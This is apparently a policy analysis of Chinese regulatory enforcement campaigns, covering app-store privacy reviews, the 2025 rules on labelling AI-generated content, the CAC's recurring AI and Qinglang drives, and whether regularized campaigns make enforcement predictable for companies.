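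Every month or two, officials choose a set of apps, usually popular ones, and test them for privacy violations. They name the offending apps in a public bulletin. Each app's company typically has five business days to fix the problem, and if the new version fails, officials tell app stores to remove it. The stores also review new apps before publishing them, and each store writes its own standards based on the government's rules and notices.

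Eight engineers had received conflicting reports on the same app from different stores. They blamed the stores' different testing tools, which are updated at different times. One engineer's app collected extra data only on the model of Huawei phone that the store had used for testing, so the engineer's own tests missed it. Five engineers had seen compliant apps become noncompliant when a store changed its standards. One recalled that Bluetooth information had not counted as personal data but did within a month. That is very close to the critics' argument, because the legal position of an unchanged app had shifted.

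Engineers also believed that stores checked popular apps by hand and mainly used automated tests for the rest. If so, a company can't safely copy what a less popular competitor gets away with. Jing and colleagues caution that engineers see little of the stores' internal procedures, so this needs checking with the stores.

The five-day deadline made every disagreement more serious. Engineers had to confirm the report with lawyers and security staff, reproduce the fault and sometimes persuade an outside supplier to change its code. Some employers cut engineers' pay or bonuses over violations, even when the business model or the app's design had partly caused them.

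The campaigns also had benefits. Six engineers thought the campaigns had reduced the number of apps that invade people's privacy. One had worked on a flashlight app that accessed users' calendars and signed them up for unauthorized charges. Others described clearer privacy policies and more careful data collection. Jing and colleagues also cite outside research that found fewer apps collecting device identifiers after the campaigns began. Removals were rare relative to the number of reviews. By June 2022 the ministry had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps, and stores had removed at least 3,000, or about one in a thousand.

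Some companies seem to have learned how to pass a store's review without obeying the rules. One engineer said it was common to switch off intrusive features remotely during the review and switch them back on after approval. Others described companies that wrote excessive data collection into their privacy policies, knowing that stores would generally accept whatever the policy disclosed. This evasion makes the system less fair to honest companies, which do the work of complying and still risk a surprise rejection.

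Eighteen interviews can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is. Jing and colleagues recruited mainly from online groups that discuss privacy compliance, which may attract people who are having trouble with it. The engineers criticized app stores and their own employers but never the central government, which the researchers think may reflect self-censorship. The interviews could therefore exaggerate some problems and understate others.

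It is also unclear how much of the inconsistency comes from campaigns. Private stores with different tools would probably disagree even under steady enforcement. The evidence linking campaigns to changing standards is stronger, since engineers said stores often revised their standards as the campaigns were updated. This matters for AI because some of the same stores rechecked approved apps during the 2026 AI drive.

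### Missing labels in spring 2025

Chinese authorities issued new Measures on labelling AI-generated content on 14 March 2025, to take effect on 1 September, according to *China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. But the 2025 AI drive, which began on 30 April, already listed missing labels among its targets, and Jiang reported in June that they were a main focus. A company that had planned to be ready by September might reasonably have felt caught off guard.

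That complaint is only partly justified, because rules on deep synthesis had required labels since 10 January 2023. The table compares the failures listed in the drive with those rules, translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), and with the later rules in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

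| Failure listed in April 2025 | Duty under the 2023 rules | Detail added from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No visible label | Label content that might confuse or mislead the public | Where to put labels in text, audio, images and video |
| No hidden label | Add a mark that doesn't interfere with use | What information to put in the file's metadata |
| No labelling tool or prompt for users | Provide a tool for other AI content and tell users about it | Users must declare AI content when they publish it |
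| Platform fails to monitor and identify AI content | No general duty for platforms that only distribute it | Check metadata and warn of confirmed, possible or suspected AI content |

A company offering face-swapping or voice imitation should have known in April 2025 that its output needed both a conspicuous label and a less obtrusive mark. The CAC presented the Measures as a refinement of earlier requirements, in a statement reposted by zgm.cn. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025) likewise describes them as implementing existing rules. The CAC had also given a warning in February, when China Daily reported that its plans for the year included enforcing clear labelling.

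The exact label format was less certain. The 2023 rules required marks and conspicuous labels but did not specify what the metadata should contain. The drive's list used the terms "explicit" and "implicit", which the new Measures define and the 2023 rules do not use. A careful company could have adopted the new format early, but it had less than seven weeks between the publication of the Measures and the start of the drive, instead of the five and a half months it seemed to have before the Measures took effect.

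Platforms that only distributed other people's content had the best grounds for complaint. The 2023 rules required providers of deep synthesis services to review what their own tools produced, but did not require every social platform to look for AI content made elsewhere. Other Chinese rules on online content may have partly required this. If officials penalized a platform in May 2025 only for lacking the detection system described in the Measures, they applied a standard four months before it took effect. The published totals do not separate labelling cases, so it is impossible to tell whether this happened.

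Companies also had little guidance on the likely penalty. The 2023 rules leave punishment to other laws, and the labelling Measures don't specify liability either, as HSF Kramer notes in *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC* (2025). The CAC has since given more guidance. MLex's *China sets new administrative penalty benchmarks for Internet regulators* (2025) describes five tiers, from no penalty to an aggravated one, with conditions for each. The benchmarks took effect on 1 August 2025, just after the three-month drive was due to end. They should make fines easier to predict, but will probably help less when a company's main risk is rejection by an app store.

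By 2026, the CAC was enforcing the labelling duty in more than one way. TechNode reported that during its February campaign against unlabelled AI content, the CAC also ordered platforms to step up their inspections. On 28 April it announced action under standing laws and rules against the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for labelling failures. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists the measures as regulatory talks, orders to fix the problem, warnings and stricter accountability for staff. The next AI campaign began on 30 April.

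This looks like two-track enforcement, but the campaign and routine inspectors required the same label, so an AI company could satisfy both. A Jiangsu chemical plant sometimes could not, and polluters complained about such contradictory demands. There is no published case of officials penalizing a company that had labelled its content correctly.

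## The case that campaigns have become a regular, readable part of regulation

A regulator with limited staff has to choose which violations to pursue first, whether or not it runs campaigns. Companies often have to guess these priorities under routine enforcement, but the CAC publishes them for a special action. If the campaigns also return every year and enforce rules that are already public, companies may learn more about the regulator's priorities from them than from routine enforcement. The Next Web assumes this regularity when it calls Qinglang "an annual enforcement mechanism".

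This helps a company only if the announcements come early and are detailed enough to act on, and if each year's campaign is reasonably similar to the last.

### A yearly calendar

The CAC announced its Qinglang priorities for 2025 on 21 February, according to MLex's *AI misuse, minors' online content safety targeted in China's new campaign* (2025). AI misuse was a central focus. China Daily listed the planned measures as closer oversight of AI-generated content, enforcement of labelling, and penalties for using AI to spread misinformation or manipulate opinion through "internet water armies" (people paid to post comments). Companies therefore had almost ten weeks' notice before the AI drive itself became public on 30 April, as Xinhua's *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025) reported.

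The agenda predicted the drive's targets fairly well, including missing labels, AI rumours and fake accounts. Unfiled models, "undressing" apps and voice cloning were prominent in the first phase but don't appear in China Daily's summary of the agenda. However, a company offering a chatbot to the public without a filing had little need of a warning, since the filing duty was by then more than a year old.

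Other items on the 2025 agenda returned in 2026, including the protection of minors during the summer break and false rumours that damage businesses. Such rumours closely resemble the "malicious hyping" that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) targeted for two months under its *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright: Optimizing the Online Business Environment"* (2026). The table compares the seasonal drives that touched on algorithms or AI. The January 2025 date comes from Cai, the February 2026 date from Jiang's *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (2026), and the July 2026 date from a CAC announcement carried by Xinhua.

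| Time of year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring Festival | From 19 January, one month; included extra checks on recommendation algorithms | From 12 February, one month; included AI misuse |
| Late spring | From 30 April, three months; AI misuse | From 30 April, four months; AI misuse |
| Summer | On the February agenda; protection of minors | Announced 20 July, four months; protection of minors, including from AI content |

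By 2026 a company could have guessed most of this calendar from the previous year's. Between mid-February and mid-November 2026, there were at most about seven weeks without a drive that covered AI in some way. Enforcement this frequent is easy to plan for because it makes sense to comply all year.

The July 2026 announcement shows that a drive can be based on a published rule. In the drive's second phase, officials were to check platforms' recommendations against a set of Measures that classify online information harmful to minors, and to test how a platform verifies users who enter or leave its special mode for minors. In April 2026, the CAC and two other authorities also announced which sectors that year's drives on personal information would cover, including online advertising, education, healthcare and finance, according to LexisNexis' *Three Authorities Launch 2026 Series of Special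 Campaigns on Personal Information Protection* (2026).

Improvement has not been steady, however. The CAC published its plan for the 2025 Qinglang series but does not seem to have done so for 2026. Officials evidently had a plan that year, since the 2026 notice on business rumours refers to "work arrangements" for the series.

### The 2024 checklist

The checklist issued with the November 2024 algorithm notice was far more specific than an agenda, which lists only topics. Companies could use it to check themselves before officials did.

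Much of the checklist turns general duties into requirements a company can test. For example, users must be able to switch off personalized recommendations. Cai explains that when a user does so, the checklist requires the platform to stop recommending immediately, keep the rest of the service working, and not pester the user with pop-ups to switch recommendations back on. A platform must also publish how it ranks its trending lists and illustrate the method with examples.

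The items on pricing are clear in one place and vague in another. Lawyers could argue at length about which price differences are "unreasonable" under the 2022 rules, but an engineer can simply check the checklist's rule on original prices. However, Cai points out that most differential pricing now works through coupons and discounts, where the checklist mainly requires platforms to explain their terms. So Cai has to work out the limits from general principles:

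- Random coupons are usually safe, because the algorithm doesn't use personal data.
- Rewards for taking part in a promotion are safe if everyone who does the same thing gets the same reward.
- Sending parents coupons for toddler products is probably acceptable, but varying the discount among those parents by income or spending power is risky.

This advice is sensible, but it is one lawyer's interpretation, and an inspector's might differ. It is also unclear what legal weight the checklist has kept since the drive ended in February 2025. A careful company will probably keep following it anyway, because a CAC official promised regular inspections afterwards.

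### Does repetition make a campaign stronger or weaker?

Research on pollution control suggests that repetition changes how a campaign works. In *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025) study China's central environmental inspections, in which Beijing sends teams to the provinces in recurring waves. They call the inspections a regularized campaign, meaning one that combines the force of a campaign with the stability of an institution.

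The argument is mainly about local regulators, who often put the local economy ahead of orders from the central government. An official who wants to protect a big employer can wait out a single crackdown. But if inspectors are coming back, the next wave may uncover whatever the official neglected in the meantime. Repeated campaigns also signal that the central government is still interested.

Shen and colleagues tested this with company-level data from several confidential government sources. Before the inspections, companies with more economic influence violated more environmental standards but received fewer penalties. Those gaps narrowed significantly once the inspections became an institution, and the improvement lasted both during and between waves.

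That should help companies without connections, because their treatment should depend more on their conduct. But China was also tightening pollution control in other ways during those years, so the inspections may not explain the whole change, and the result is hard for others to check because the data are confidential. The study also measures how equally regulators treat companies, not how well companies can predict enforcement. Shutting down a whole region treats large and small plants equally but leaves them all unsure what to expect. Some of the factories that suffered from two-track enforcement were operating during the study period.

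Xu and Ma (2025) offer more direct evidence on predictability in *Still Accurate to Call It “Campaign-Style”?*, which follows 25 years of a project to clean up the Huai River basin. The central government revised its use of campaigns there twice, through what they call “campaign package restrictions” and a “technology-based adjustment”. They conclude that the result is a hybrid, with the predictability of conventional administration and the flexibility of a campaign. They also think the change raises questions about the pace, stability and legitimacy of turning campaigns into institutions. The pace matters for AI companies because the CAC held its first AI drive only in 2025.

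In Zhou's theory, a campaign works by jolting officials out of their habits. As campaigns become more frequent and routine, the ordinary bureaucracy is likely to transform them, and they become "less effective as a mobilizational weapon". Zhou adds that mobilization can also turn into ritual. Officials and companies that expect a drive every April can have their paperwork ready for it.

The results from the environmental inspections count against Zhou here, since they seem to have kept working after they became regular, though a loss of force might take longer to show. Such a loss would have some benefit for predictability, because a drive that no longer shocks anyone is close to an ordinary inspection season, which companies can plan for. The danger is that leaders will notice the loss of force and try to restore it, most easily by doing something nobody expects.

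### Standing mechanisms and limits on officials

China had more than 180 internet laws and regulations by December 2025, according to a CAC count reported in Xinhua's *China builds cyber legal framework with over 180 laws, regulations* (2026). China's leaders have said they want officials to apply these rules steadily, which is harder than publishing them.

On 28 November 2025, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China should improve its "long-term mechanisms" for governing online content. People's Daily reported that Xi asked for more forward-looking and precise governance, and for safety supervision that distinguishes between types and levels of risk. But he also told officials to strike hard at online abuses, and to use these campaigns to find and repair weak points in governance. On this view, campaigns help build the long-term mechanisms,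 and nothing in the speech suggests ending the campaigns. Five months later, the CAC launched an AI campaign that was a month longer than the previous one.

The State Council, China's cabinet, has been much more critical of campaigns. On 30 December 2024, during the algorithm drive, the State Council's General Office issued an Opinion that complains of arbitrary and "campaign-style" inspections of companies. An agency that wants to hold a special inspection must now meet several conditions:

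- It must show a real need and limit the inspection's scope, content and duration.
- It must stay within a yearly limit on the number of special inspections.
- It must get its plan approved, normally by a government at county level or above, and publish it.
- It must not inspect every company because of one company's fault, which the Opinion compares to making everyone take medicine when one person is ill.

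Agencies can add an urgent inspection if the risk is serious, but they have to amend the plan. The Opinion also bans inspection quotas and lets companies refuse an inspection that breaks the rules. Local governments have followed with their own rules. In July 2025 the city government of Dongguan, a manufacturing centre in Guangdong province, told its departments to publish their inspection standards, frequency caps and special inspection plans on a provincial website. The effort to restrain campaigns somewhat resembled a campaign itself. Hangzhou's city government notes, in the background to its draft rules, that a central economic conference in December 2024 had called for a "special action" to regulate enforcement against companies.

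It is unclear how far the Opinion binds a Qinglang drive. The General Office addressed it to provincial governments and to ministries and agencies under the State Council. The CAC sends its orders for drives through Party channels. The 2026 notice on business rumours, for example, went to the cyberspace offices of provincial Party committees. Largely the same people staff the Party and government sides, so a cyberspace office that inspects a company as a government agency should presumably follow the Opinion. But the Opinion deals with inspections. It sets no conditions for ordering a platform to delete posts and doesn't cover an app store's decision to reject an app.

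The CAC's penalty benchmarks, in force since August 2025, clearly bind its offices. They require officials to tell a company the reasons and standards behind a penalty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted regulations* (2025). Cooperation and minor first offences count in a company's favour, while repeat offences count against it. Local offices may refine the benchmarks within the framework set by their superiors, and officials may depart from them with approval if the result would be unfair. Some grounds for a heavier penalty are broad. For example, Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, lists serious harm to the security of online content, which could describe much of what Qinglang drives target.

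An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with much higher maximum fines. According to CCTV News (2026), a new article in the law confirms that companies can receive a lighter penalty, or none, where the general law on administrative penalties allows it.

These limits on penalties matter only when officials impose a penalty, and they often prefer to talk to the company instead. Regulators in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, held 259 enforcement interviews in 2025 and penalized 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*. If a company redesigns a product after such an interview, regulators may never apply the benchmarks.

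### Reading Beijing's politics

Companies can also read AI rules as signals of what Beijing wants from the industry. Zhang argues that China's recent AI legislation, including the 2023 rules on generative AI, gives the public little protection and matters more for what it communicates. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argued that laws affect behaviour by conveying information and helping people coordinate, apart from any threat of sanctions. On her reading, the strict-looking rules signalled to companies and local governments that the state wanted AI to grow.

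In a summary published by the University of Cologne, Zhang describes the approach as strict control of information alongside friendly treatment of industry. A company could use this to make a rough forecast that regulators will be strict about political content and patient about harms such as job losses or discrimination. Some later events support her. The journalist Jin Xin reported that a single article of the amended Cybersecurity Law provides for safety supervision as well as state support for AI research, training data and computing power. The CAC also praised several leading AI developers during the 2026 drive. But both AI drives targeted products that mainly hurt individuals, such as undressing apps, so regulators are strict about more than political speech.

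Zhang says the leniency depends on conditions that a company can watch, including a weak economy since early 2023, American limits on chip exports, and the fact that AI's harms had not yet threatened social stability. Leaders had also learned from the technology crackdown of 2020–22 how badly harsh measures can frighten investors. A serious AI accident, or unrest over lost jobs, could quickly outweigh these reasons. A company that follows Chinese politics closely may therefore correctly expect leniency this year and still get almost no warning when it ends.

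### Who gets hit, and by what standard

Critics can object that the calendar shows only when enforcement will come. Defenders can fairly answer that the targets are predictable too, at least for basic duties such as filing. The 2026 drive examined AI models' registration and safety reviews, as Xinhua reported, and the 2025 drive had also gone after products that skipped these steps. But the list of targets has grown. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) describes new attention to data poisoning and to security threats from digital humans and AI agents. A company building agents in 2025 would have learned little from that year's list about what inspectors might ask the next spring.

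The objection is much harder to answer for content standards. In September 2025 the Beijing cyberspace office, under the CAC's guidance, penalized Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance. Jiang (2025), in *China's cyberspace regulator penalizes Toutiao for presenting 'harmful information'*, quotes the CAC's complaint that the app had placed "problematic items" on its main trending list and "undermined the online ecosystem". The items about trending lists that Cai discusses would have helped Toutiao little, because they cover how a platform should rank and record topics. A platform could publish its ranking method, keep every log and still face the same penalty over a topic that officials disliked. The CAC may prefer to leave this standard loose, since a precise one would show platforms how far they could go.
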